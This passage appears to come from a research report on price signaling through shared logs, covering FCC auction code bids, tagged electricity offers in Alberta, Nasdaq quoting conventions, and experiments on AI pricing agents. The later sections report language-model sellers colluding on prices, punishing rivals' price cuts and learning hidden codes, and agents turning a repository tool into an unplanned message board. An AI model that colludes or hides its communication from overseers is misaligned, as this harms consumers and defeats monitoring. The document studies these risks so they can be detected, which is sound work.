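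To find such cases, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids in the auction for a bidder that had just lost its high bid to a rival and then outbid that rival in a market where it had shown no recent interest. They checked 559 candidates by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of signaling, some lasting several rounds. They counted a bout as successful if the signaling bidder placed the winning bid on the license it wanted within five rounds.

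| | Bouts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| With code bids | 23 | 12 |
| Without code bids | 14 | 7 |

Both methods worked about half the time, so a code was not necessary. The numbers are too small to show whether one helped. The selection of cases was also partly subjective, and bids with codes were easier to find. Cramton and Schwartz left out some cases where a rival gave up after a single bid without a code, because they could not rule out coincidence.

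### Effects on prices

Six of the 153 registered bidders signaled regularly. They won 476 licenses, or about 40% of the spectrum by population covered. On the D and E blocks, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same.

Some of the gap on the D and E blocks came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per person. The other bidders that did not signal paid $3.58 on average. After adjusting for Sprint's purchases and for differences between markets, such as population and the number of early bidders, Cramton and Schwartz still estimated that signaling bidders paid less, at $3.06 against $4.41 on the D and E blocks and $1.23 against $1.47 on the F block.

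However, the licenses that bidders won after signaling did not sell for appreciably less. Cramton and Schwartz used prices in markets where they had found no signals to predict what those licenses would have sold for without signaling. They estimated that the government lost between $12.3 million and $17.5 million in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The punishing bids also raised prices by an estimated $5.5 million in the markets where bidders placed them.

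Cramton and Schwartz gave two reasons to doubt that this small loss meant signaling was harmless. First, bidders signal where they are already competing for a license, so prices there may be unusually high. The price of the Rochester license almost doubled between round 46 and US West's winning bid. Second, the threat of punishment may keep rivals away from other licenses, which then sell cheaply without anyone signaling. An inspector who compares only markets with and without visible signals would miss that loss.

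The lower prices that the six bidders paid are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. A patient or well-informed bidder might both signal more and buy more cheaply. AT&T also rarely signaled, starting only 4 of the 37 bouts, yet it won 223 of the group's 476 licenses. However, AT&T paid more per person than the other five on average, so leaving it out would widen the price gap between the group and the other bidders.

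The study began with the two economists' work advising the Department of Justice. They cautioned that the apparent signaling might be coincidental and that their interpretations were only hypotheses, and they made no claims about what any bidder intended.

### The Mercury PCS case

There is direct evidence of intent for one of the six, Mercury PCS. *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Ginsburg, 2002), a federal appeals court ruling, reports that the executive responsible for Mercury's bidding strategy admitted that the company had used code bids to threaten other bidders.

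Mercury was competing with High Plains Wireless for the F-block license in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). High Plains also held the high bid in Amarillo (market 013). In round 117, Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, ending the bid with Amarillo's market number as a warning. When High Plains kept bidding, Mercury bid $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending that bid with Lubbock's number. Mercury continued to use both codes until round 127. High Plains then stopped bidding for Lubbock, and Mercury stopped bidding for Amarillo.

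The Department of Justice called this an agreement to divide the two licenses and said that High Plains had been willing to pay more for Lubbock. But High Plains was not a willing partner, since it asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury from the auction. A covert signal that contains a threat has to be clear to its target, which can then report it.

In 1997, the FCC fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 for each improper signal. FCC rules prohibited bidders from disclosing their bids or bidding strategies to one another "in any manner". RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case* quotes Mercury's defense that its use of the digits was "nothing more than gamesmanship". Its lawyer said that many other bidders had done the same. He also argued that if the FCC took its rule literally, every public bid would break it, because a bid's amount is part of its substance.

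The FCC withdrew the fine in 1998 because it concluded that its rule had not given Mercury fair notice that code bids were prohibited. Mercury also kept its licenses, including Lubbock. High Plains appealed, and in January 2002 the court upheld the FCC's decision. Ginsburg wrote that the rule "probably did prohibit" what Mercury had done, but that the FCC could reasonably consider it ambiguous. The FCC had expected that bidders might use an open auction to enforce agreements made elsewhere, but not that they could reach an agreement through the bids themselves.

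The Department of Justice separately filed antitrust suits against Mercury and two other bidders, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding, and proposed settlements on the same day (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1999) closed the Mercury case without a trial or an admission. Mercury had to stop putting codes in its bids, but it paid no damages. The Department had considered seeking damages but decided that a trial would be too costly and risky.

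By then, the FCC had changed its auctions so that bidders could no longer choose the last digits of their bids. If an operator leaves such a choice open in a shared log and wants to be able to penalize sellers for misusing it, it should state in advance that an accurate entry can still break the rules if its author uses the digits, codes or timing to signal rivals.

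## Price endings that identified sellers or fixed a convention

Bidders in the FCC auction could see who had placed each bid. In Alberta, Canada, the electricity market's operator kept sellers' names out of its log for 60 days, but two large sellers wrote their offers in patterns that rivals could have used to identify them. On the Nasdaq stock market, dealers' names were public, and the dispute was about price endings they avoided.

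### Alberta's hourly list of offers

Alberta's power companies sell electricity through a separate auction for each hour. In the years at issue, a company could divide each plant's output into up to seven blocks and set a price for each, from $0 to $999.99 (Canadian) per megawatt-hour. The operator bought the cheapest blocks first until it had met demand. The last block it needed set the market price, and every seller received the average of that price over the hour. Offering power at $936.47 instead of $936.00 would rarely change a block's place in the order, so a company could choose the cents almost freely.

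From July 2000 to May 2017, the operator published a log called the Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour ended. It listed the price and quantity of every offer for that hour, without the names of companies or plants. Companies could change their prices for an hour until two hours before it began. A company could therefore read its rivals' offers for the previous hour at 6:10 a.m. and still change its own offers for the hour starting at 9:00.

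The five largest companies controlled about two-thirds of generating capacity. Alberta let each of them charge far more than its costs, because companies had to pay for their plants out of what they earned in this market. But companies were not allowed to coordinate their prices.

In *Electricity Market Data Transparency*, Baziliauskas, Sanderson and Yatchew (2011) warned Alberta's market monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, that sellers might be able to work out rivals' offers from the published data. They suggested delaying publication, among other remedies. But every company that responded to the monitor's consultation wanted to keep at least the existing level of disclosure, mainly because it helped them forecast prices. In slides from June 2013, the monitor listed tagging, or marking offers so that competitors can recognize them, under the heading "Thin ice".

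That August, the monitor accused large sellers of using the list to coordinate on higher prices. It gave as examples ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 when it alleged sellers had tagged their offers, but it did not publish the patterns. The system operator called the price-fixing "miniscule" in the long run, according to the trade news site PYMNTS.

### Two patterns

Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for the patterns using data in which the monitor had identified the sellers. They concentrated on offers above $100, which was more than the running cost of any plant. One large company, TransCanada, chose its cents according to the day of the month:

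| Day of the month | Price endings, in cents |
|---|---|
| 1, 8, 15, 22, 29 | 06, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51, 60 |
| 2, 9, 16, 23, 30 | 07, 16, 25, 34, 43, 52, 61 |
| 3, 10, 17, 24, 31 | 08, 17, 26, 35, 44, 53, 62 |
| 4, 11, 18, 25 | 09, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54, 63 |
| 5, 12, 19, 26 | 19, 28, 37, 46, 55, 64, 73 |
| 6, 13, 20, 27 | 29, 38, 47, 56, 65, 74, 83 |
| 7, 14, 21, 28 | 39, 48, 57, 66, 75, 84, 93 |

The endings within a day are nine cents apart. From January 2011 to June 2013, 86.5% of TransCanada's offers above $100 fitted the pattern. The pattern allows only 7 of the 100 possible endings each day, so about 7% would have fitted if the company had chosen its cents at random. A rival that knew the pattern and attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the rival. Only about 2% of nonmatching offers were TransCanada's.

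Capital Power, another large company, sometimes offered four or more blocks at prices one dollar apart, such as $936, $937, $938 and $939. This pattern was harder to recognize. If a third company, ATCO, had attributed such offers to Capital Power, it would have been right about 80% of the time, but the other large rivals would have been right only about a third of the time. ATCO often made whole-dollar offers close to Capital Power's, which the others could mistake for part of the pattern, but ATCO could first remove its own offers from the list.

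TransCanada used its pattern in nearly every hour, whatever the level of demand, so rivals could use it to identify TransCanada's offers but not to infer what the company planned that day. Capital Power used its pattern in only about 10% of hours, mostly on days of higher demand, so its appearance could itself be a message. In peak hours with the pattern, Capital Power priced about 55% of its output above $800, compared with less than 25% in other peak hours.

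### How a tagged block could invite higher prices

Suppose TransCanada is thinking of raising the price of some coal power from $20 to $900. If its rivals are offering plenty of cheaper power, the operator will buy theirs and TransCanada will lose the sale. TransCanada wants to know whether a rival has priced a lot of power out of the market and will keep it there for the rest of the day. It can't learn this from an anonymous block at $974, because the block's owner might cut the price a few hours later.

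The monitor alleged that rivals could learn from a tag whose block it was and that the owner intended to keep the price high, which assured them that they could raise their own prices without being undercut by the owner. The owner gave up sales from the expensive block but still profited, because the higher market price applied to the power it did sell.

*Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown and Eckert, 2019) describes offers that fit this account. On March 8, 2013, Capital Power offered 467 megawatts at $974 to $980 throughout the day, using its one-dollar steps. TransCanada initially offered most of its power at low prices that day. By early evening, it had moved 320 megawatts to between $835 and $950, just below Capital Power's block. The market price reached $850 that night.

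TransCanada raised offers in this way on 85% of the days when Capital Power used its pattern. But it also did so on other days when spare capacity was low, and a company acting alone has good reason to charge more when power is scarce.

### Other explanations for the patterns

People in the industry told Brown and Eckert that companies might mark their offers to find them quickly in the public data. An employee might also follow a pattern for personal reasons, such as boredom. Or companies may have used the patterns to settle on one of several sets of prices that were each stable without collusion. That would be signaling, but it would not require anyone to give up profit in the short run.

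Private labeling explains TransCanada's pattern quite well. A company could offer seven blocks per plant and TransCanada used seven endings a day, so the endings may have numbered the blocks. Changing them daily could have helped a trader notice an offer left over from the day before. Whatever the company intended, any rival that worked out the numbering would still have been able to identify TransCanada. Private labeling explains Capital Power's pattern less well, since a trader would need to find the company's offers on ordinary days too.

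TransCanada's pattern started in May 2010, shortly after the monitor took the position that companies could use their market power as long as they acted alone. It ended in August 2013, about when the monitor published its accusation, and had not returned by the end of 2016, when the data stop. The timing suggests that TransCanada stopped because of the accusation, but a company with an innocent labeling system might also have dropped it to avoid suspicion. Capital Power kept using its pattern into 2014.

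### The 2017 ruling

The monitor asked the province's regulator, the Alberta Utilities Commission, to hold a hearing on the list. In May 2017, a majority of the commission reached three conclusions, which Brown and colleagues quote:

- On the balance of probabilities, publishing the list had in certain market conditions helped sellers increase their market power, which led to prices that did not reflect a competitive market.
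- Sellers could potentially use the data for signaling to help them coordinate.
- The evidence did not show that the list had facilitated coordinated behavior "in any specific instance".

The commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the list, and the operator did so within days.

Brown and colleagues point out that the monitor's report for the hearing did not mention tagging, and that none of the statistical evidence dealt with pricing patterns. The third conclusion therefore does not mean that the commission examined the price endings and found them harmless. Most of the evidence concerned what each seller could gain on its own from seeing its rivals' offers, and the commission could end publication on that ground without deciding whether anyone had colluded.

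### Profits that Capital Power gave up

Brown and Eckert tested whether the companies' offers made sense for sellers acting alone. Colluding sellers pass up the short-run gain from undercutting, so Brown and Eckert looked for profit each company could have made by changing its offers. For each hour from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m. in 2013, they estimated a company's expected profit from its actual offers, using 1,000 simulated levels of demand and wind power. They repeated the estimate for alternative offers, such as moving all the company's high offers up or down in steps of $100, while holding its rivals' offers fixed.

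The table shows how much more Capital Power could have expected to earn per hour from the best alternative.

| Spare capacity in the market | Days with the pattern | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of hours | $22,183 | $9,206 |
| Second quarter | $15,952 | $2,174 |
| Third quarter | $4,986 | $730 |
| Highest quarter | $2,603 | $538 |

The largest figure is 18.5% of Capital Power's average hourly profit, which Brown and Eckert put at about $120,000. A simple strategy of cutting its high offers by $200 in every hour would have increased the company's expected profit on days with the pattern. The result also held when Brown and Eckert allowed for the cost of starting up gas plants.

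The method tends to overstate what a company knowingly gave up, because it calculates the best alternative for each hour from rivals' actual offers, which the company could not see when it set its own. The difference between the two kinds of day is therefore better evidence than the amounts themselves, and it supports the view that Capital Power was leading prices upward when it used the pattern.

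The evidence on TransCanada is weaker. TransCanada also passed up profit, but to earn more it would often have had to cut its offers sharply in one hour and raise them in the next. There was also little sign that it gave up more profit when Capital Power used its pattern. ATCO's offers were consistent with maximizing its own profit.

### The effect of the list on prices

Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimated what the list cost consumers. They used confidential records of when companies changed each offer to undo the price changes made in the last hour before the deadline, after the final usable list came out. They then recalculated the market price for all 52,584 hours from 2010 to 2015. The late changes had raised the average price by $2.48 per megawatt-hour, or 4.2%, which added about $1.14 billion to the value of the electricity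 that Albertans used over the six years. They raised the price in 14% of hours and lowered it in 23%, but the increases were much larger.

The estimate could be too high if companies made some late changes because of other news, such as a plant failure, or too low if they also used earlier lists that the method ignores. Brown and colleagues object that such calculations leave companies' initial offers unchanged, although a company that knew it would see no list might have made different ones. Two of the three authors worked for the monitor, which had asked for the list to end.

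Olmstead and colleagues attribute the increase to companies independently learning how much they could charge. Their main example is the hour from 9 to 10 a.m. on September 6, 2011. The list published shortly after 6 a.m. showed no offers between $620 and $955.65. By 7 a.m., companies had moved 542 megawatts of offers for the 9 a.m. hour to between $920.56 and $955.01, just below the top of that gap. The market price was $848.80, compared with an estimated $295.43 without the late changes.

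A company could see that gap without knowing who made the offers. But the new offers also carried the patterns. Of the 542 megawatts, 332 had TransCanada's price endings for the sixth day of the month, and Capital Power's gas plants offered another 140 at exactly $925, $926 and $927. The estimated price effect does not distinguish between what companies learned from the anonymous prices and what they learned by recognizing one another, so the $1.14 billion cannot be attributed to tagging alone.

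### Odd eighths on Nasdaq

On Nasdaq in the early 1990s, competing dealers posted a bid to buy a stock and a higher ask to sell it. They earned the difference, called the spread. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple, almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

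If every dealer quotes only in even eighths, the best bid and the best ask must be at least 25 cents apart. This convention let dealers keep spreads wide without negotiating each price, and it was easy to police because a single odd-eighth quote showed that a dealer had broken it. Sellers in the copier-paper market could similarly charge only multiples of $10, which would rule out small price cuts and make any other price conspicuous.

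Christie and Schultz's data showed that the quotes were missing but not that dealers had agreed to avoid them, and they raised implicit collusion as a question. Critics replied that traders in competitive markets also favor round numbers, and that popular stocks had so many dealers that collusion was unlikely. A preference for round numbers does not easily explain why dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths on May 27, 1994, as newspapers were reporting the findings. Spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. This suggests that costs had not required the wide spreads, but it does not show how the dealers had come to avoid odd eighths.

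The Department of Justice sued 24 dealers in 1996 over what it called a quoting convention. It alleged that traders had enforced the convention partly by phoning dealers who broke it. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to record a sample of their traders' calls. Dealers also paid about $1 billion to settle private lawsuits.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lewis, who found that US gasoline prices were higher and changed less in places where stations often ended them in 5 or 9. Lewis suggested that such endings might help stations settle on a common price.

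### Why removing names does not make a log anonymous

Alberta's operator removed sellers' names from the published offers but let them choose the cents in their prices, and a few digits are enough to identify a seller. Publishing offers only in price bands, as Baziliauskas and colleagues suggested, would have hidden the cents.

Some sellers would still have been identifiable by the quantities they offered. Among offers above $100, ATCO made 89% of the offers for exactly 46 megawatt-hours, Capital Power made 92% of those for 51, and TransAlta made all of those for 230 or 270. These sizes may reflect the capacity of particular plants, so a seller can be recognizable without trying to be. In the copier-paper market, a seller whose truck holds 14 pallets might identify itself each time it logs a full load.

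Rivals can recognize sellers more easily than outsiders can, because each seller can first remove its own entries, as ATCO could. If A, B and C post to an anonymous log, A only has to tell B from C, and a tag that only B uses is enough. Alberta's rivals could also check their guesses, because the operator published the names after 60 days. A longer delay would have made them wait longer to learn a pattern, but TransCanada kept the same one for more than three years. Brown and colleagues found signs that some companies responded differently to different rivals while the names were still hidden.

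Buyers usually lack these advantages. A buyer that wants to avoid late deliveries needs to know which seller posted each entry, but it may make too few purchases to learn the sellers' habits. Removing names from a shared log can therefore keep honest buyers from recognizing reliable sellers while the sellers still recognize one another.

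## Whether pricing agents develop signaling conventions by themselves

In the airline and spectrum cases, people devised the signals and other people worked out what they meant. AI sellers might instead arrive at a code by trial and error, without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that pricing agents often reach high prices without exchanging messages, and that some language models with a shared goal have learned private codes. No published experiment seems to have combined the two by letting competing sellers learn a code and use it to raise prices.

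### Lewis's signaling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how words could get their meanings by convention, when people seem to need words to agree on a convention. He answered with a simple game. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal, which initially has no meaning. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the receiver chooses it.

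*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the smallest version of the game, which has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Suppose seller A in the copier-paper market knows whether it will raise its price on Monday or keep it. Seller B has to choose between the same two acts, and for now both sellers profit only if they do the same thing. Code 7 can mean "raise" and code 4 "keep", or the other way round. These two conventions both work perfectly, so the sellers cannot work out by reasoning alone which one to use.

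Lewis thought that people often make such choices by picking whatever stands out. The FCC's market numbers stood out for US West and McLeod. The word "weather" has no such obvious link to a price increase, but sellers can still settle on a meaning by learning. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how little intelligence such learning requires.

### Learning a code from two reason codes

In the simplest learning rule, each player draws balls from urns. A has one urn for weeks when it plans to raise its price and another for weeks when it plans to keep its price the same. Both urns contain balls marked 4 and 7. B has one urn for each code it might read, with balls marked "raise" and "keep". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind.

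Each week, A draws a ball from the urn for its plan and posts the code marked on it. B draws from the urn for the code it reads and takes the action marked on the ball it draws. Each seller then returns its ball, and adds another of the same kind only if the two sellers did the same thing.

Suppose that in the first week A plans to raise its price, draws a 7, and B draws "raise".

| Urn | At the start | After this success |
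|---|---|---|
| A plans to raise | One 4, one 7 | One 4, two 7s |
| A plans to keep | One 4, one 7 | One 4, one 7 |
| B reads code 4 | One "raise", one "keep" | One "raise", one "keep" |
| B reads code 7 | One "raise", one "keep" | Two "raise", one "keep" |

The next time A plans to raise its price, it posts code 7 with probability 2/3, and B then raises its price with probability 2/3. A posts code 4 with probability 1/3, and B then raises its price with probability 1/2. The chance that they match is:

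2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%

It was 50% a week earlier. The success also affects weeks when A plans to keep its price. Code 7 now works only a third of the time in those weeks, while code 4 still works half the time, so A's second urn tends to fill with 4s. Code 4 therefore drifts toward meaning "keep" as code 7 comes to mean "raise".

In *Learning to Signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that this process ends in one of the two perfect codes with probability 1. Because the game is symmetric, each code is equally likely. Neither seller needs to model the other or know that it is communicating. The proof concerns the long run, and a market may change before the sellers settle on a code.

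### Codes that stay partly ambiguous

The proof covers two equally likely states. If A raises its price on only one Monday in twenty, B is right 95% of the time by always keeping its own price unchanged. A code could then improve B's results only slightly, and the agents could easily miss the rare successes from which they would learn it.

Learning can also stall when there are more than two states. Suppose A has three plans (raise, keep and cut) and three equally true reason codes (4, 7 and 9). The sellers may drift into this code:

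| A's plan | Code A posts | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | 4 | Raises or keeps, at random |
| Keep | 4 | Raises or keeps, at random |
| Cut | 7 or 9 | Cuts |

If the plans are equally likely, B is right two-thirds of the time. A perfect code is possible, with code 9 reserved for "raise". But B has learned to cut its price when it reads 9, so when A tries this, it earns nothing and goes back to code 4. Each further success with the existing code adds balls to the urns, which makes another attempt less likely. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) extends the analysis to any number of states and signals and proves that learning ends in imperfect codes like this one with positive probability.

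A partly ambiguous code can still be useful to colluding sellers. B would be right only a third of the time if it guessed, but with the code in this example it never misses a price cut.

### When the sellers also compete

The two players in Lewis's game want the same outcome, but sellers' interests only partly align. If B raises its price whenever it reads code 7, A gains most by posting code 7 and undercutting B. With the weekly profits used earlier, A would earn 16 instead of 10. Posting code 7 is then profitable for A whatever it plans to do, so both of A's urns fill with 7s, and B reads the same code every week and learns nothing from it.

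Economists call costless messages of this kind cheap talk. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the resulting "babbling" outcome, in which the messages carry no information and the agents ignore them. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which cheap talk failed among purely self-interested learners.

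The threat of punishment can restore the code's meaning. With that threat, A does better by keeping the high price than by undercutting, provided it values future profit enough. Both sellers then want to raise their prices on the same Monday, and choosing which Monday is close to Lewis's game again. So AI sellers would probably have to learn to punish cheating before a code for price increases could last, or learn both at once.

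Pricing agents would also have poorer feedback than Lewis's players, who find out immediately whether a signal worked. If seller B raises its price after reading code 7 and has a bad week because the schools are closed, it may wrongly blame the price increase. To overcome this noise, sellers need to remember earlier entries and what followed them, and meet the same rivals often enough for a pattern to repeat. They also need a free field that all of them can see. A detailed shared log supplies most of this, because it keeps old entries, names the sellers and shows how each one priced after every code.

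### High prices without messages

Research on pricing agents began with much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge next, given last period's prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects the estimate after seeing its profit. Pairs of these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts.

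The result may be weak evidence about real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, notes that collusion between Q-learning programs depends on details of the algorithm, and that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. These programs can also take millions of periods to learn.

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set a price in each of 300 periods. It saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the experiment in detail and repeats part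 of it.

Fish and colleagues tested two instructions, each in 21 runs. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and the second added that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. The researchers also rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had originally, which is evidence that such reasoning affected its prices.

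Garra repeated the test with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same difference, though the agents set lower prices. With the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the figures were 29% and zero. He then tested three remedies, with seven runs for each instruction. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

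| Remedy | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| A warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Damages deducted from profit for overcharging | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| A third seller charging random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Under the damages rule, the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so its effect reflects both a disrupted pattern and ordinary competition. Garra treats these effect sizes as exploratory because there were so few runs and only one model.

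The prices that agents set also depend on what information they see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, copies of Gemini 3 Flash that saw each price from the last 100 periods, including their rival's, priced near the monopoly level in the same kind of market. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup on the scale above, as did replacing the price history with a summary. A version with both changes, which also drew its prices from a probability distribution that it updated every 50 periods, scored only 0.13. Agents that saw their rival's period-by-period prices wrote about the rival in at least 96% of their notes, compared with at most 6% for those with summaries and hidden rival prices.

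One run from the same study shows how quickly a language model can exploit a rival's habits. The rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after a sale and lowering it by one step otherwise. From the third period on, the agent matched the rival's price, so the two sellers split the customers. This counted as a sale under the rule, and both prices rose until they reached the market's ceiling in period 21. The agent used only prices, but an agent could exploit a reason code in the same way if the code predicted a rival's next move.

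Agents can also coordinate on a price that stands out. In another run, four agents with period-by-period price histories failed several times to establish a high price. From period 74, all four charged the ceiling and split the profits equally. The ceiling was also the monopoly price, so they did not need a message proposing a price. Such messages would be more useful to sellers in a market without an obvious price.

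### Whether the sellers punish price cuts

An inspector cannot tell from high prices alone whether the sellers would punish a price cut, and the threat of punishment is what makes a code worth trusting. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from an agent's tendency to follow its rival's previous price. But a seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) found this pattern in agents told to ignore future profits, and it was about twice as strong as in GPT-4.

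Tran and Yu used a more direct test. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's next price in the copy and the original. A seller maximizing only its current profit would respond to a one-dollar cut by lowering its own price by roughly 30 to 45 cents. Q-learning programs lowered theirs by $1.30, which made the original cut unprofitable.

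Of the nine language-model sellers tested without further training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, matching a 10% cut almost exactly. Two of its eight sessions settled at prices typical of a cartel, and in one of them an agent's notes stated the aim of "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". When the researchers rebuilt that session and told the agents that only the current period counted, the agents lowered their prices by about 40 cents for every dollar a rival cut, as a seller without a long-run strategy would. At least one capable model can therefore meet the condition for a lasting code, but eight sessions are too few to show how often.

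Tran and Yu also trained small language models by rewarding them for profit. Models that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup and ignored their rival. Models that trained against a rival that often cheated learned to match its cuts. A price war would have stopped the cheating and recovered its cost, but no model learned to start one because the models almost never tried it. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to start them, but mostly only in situations like those where the wars had been forced.

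The same obstacle can keep agents from developing a code. In the urn model, every urn starts with a ball for each code, so A is certain to try them all. A language model that nearly always writes "weather" resembles an urn with a thousand balls for code 4 and one for code 7. It might never use "carrier delay" often enough to learn how a rival would respond.

Prices can rise even where punishment is impossible. Arslan and colleagues let Q-learning tables set prices in two-seller markets and varied whether each seller kept the same partner. Averaged over 8,000 rounds, permanent partners raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The increase also appeared when sellers could not see their rival's prices, and in that case it lasted until training ended. The researchers suggest that partners who happen to try high prices together both earn well, so both tables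 shift toward high prices, but their tests gave mixed results. A rise in prices among sellers that keep meeting is therefore not by itself evidence of a code or even of a threat.

### Experiments with a message field

Language models that can write to each other openly readily make agreements. In *Shall We Team Up* (2024), sellers with a message channel made explicit price agreements within the first 30 rounds, and sellers without one still reached high prices over a few hundred rounds. The first group could use English and the second had only prices, so neither group had to invent a code.

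Tran and Yu come closer in an experiment with two traders who privately knew an asset's value and placed orders. The traders would have earned the most together if both had traded less. Each could send the other up to 30 words per period, and the researchers told them messages did not affect prices or profits. The experiment ran for 40 sessions of 200 periods in each setting, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B.

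No cartel formed when the Qwen traders could see each other's orders, although 84% of their messages proposed acting together, excluding messages sent when the asset's value was zero and there was nothing to gain by trading. 54% proposed trading more, and only 10% proposed trading less. One trader wrote, "Let's buy in coordination to maximize profit", which would have lowered both traders' profits. These traders ended much further from the cartel outcome with messages than without them. They had the means to collude and proposed coordinating, but they didn't understand that a cartel would need to trade less. Stronger models may not have this limitation.

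The experiment by Arslan and colleagues most closely resembles agents writing in a free field of a log, because its sellers learned from their profits and could write something in every round. Each seller had a small language model that wrote a message of six tokens, or word fragments, and the researchers trained it to write messages that increased profit. The messages carried no information, since the model wrote practically the same sentence across the 48 market situations checked. Untrained models up to six times its size did the same.

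The design made a code very unlikely to develop. The messages were not an input to the table that set each seller's price, and the language model had too little influence to change the price the table ranked highest. A seller therefore had almost nothing to gain from a well-chosen message. The researchers had stated before the experiment that the channel had almost no effect. The absence of a code is weak evidence about sellers whose pricing can respond to what a rival writes.

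*Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) examines how Q-learning sellers respond to public information. In its experiment, a third party chooses what to disclose, so the sellers cannot use the disclosures to signal to each other.

### Codes learned by agents with a shared goal

Signaling has developed further among agents that share a goal. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of frontier models came to share private meanings for ordinary messages when their only feedback was whether they had succeeded at a common task. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) found that hidden codes between language models can arise unintentionally from badly chosen training rewards. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents turned a software repository tool into an improvised message board in 2026, according to Axios'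 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

These agents were not competing for customers. The first finding comes from a setting close to Lewis's game, where a sender never gains by misleading the receiver. The message board is evidence that agents will use a shared record for a purpose its operator did not plan, but it is not evidence that rivals would trust what they read there.

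The idea that a cartel could run on a learned code is therefore an inference from separate results. Some agents hold prices high, at least one model punishes price cuts, and some models learn private codes when they share a goal. Sellers that already punish cheating share the goal of raising their prices on the same day, so it is reasonable to expect that capable agents could learn a code for timing the increases. But the temptation to mislead rivals might keep the code from becoming reliable, or the agents might settle on an obvious price and not need a code.

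To test whether pricing agents develop signaling conventions by themselves, an experiment could add one field to the market that Calvano and colleagues used. After each period, each seller would post one of two codes in that field. The codes would have no direct effect on demand or profit, but sellers could use them to set their next prices. If prices rose further than in an otherwise identical market where the operator scrambled the codes, the sellers would have learned to use them.

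Q-learning programs might take a long time to develop a signaling convention by themselves. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one period, a seller's table covers 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 actions, or 3,375 estimates. If the table also includes both sellers' last codes and the choice of the next code, it covers 900 situations and 30 actions, or 27,000 estimates. Adding one bit per log entry would therefore give the seller eight times as many estimates to learn. Language models do not have to fill in such a table, so they are the more important case to test.

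## Counting the free choices in a log entry

Colluding sellers need a free choice to carry their code, whether they agree on the code or learn it. An inspector can find these choices in the log's rules before any seller has used them, and count how many bits each can carry. The count is the most a seller could communicate in one entry, not evidence that anyone is signaling. The inspector can compare it with what colluding sellers need to communicate, such as the 13-bit price proposal.

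### The procedure

1. List every field, including those that software fills in, such as times, hashes and signatures. Add the entry's position in the log.
2. Find out who determines the value of each field.
3. For each field that a seller determines, list the values that would be equally true of the same event.
4. Count the values that readers can tell apart, and take the base-2 logarithm of that number.

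One party may write a field whose value another party determines. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, the operating system writes the audit record, which includes hashes of the agent's input and output. The agent cannot edit the record, but it composes the output, so if it can word the same answer in two ways, it can choose between two hashes.

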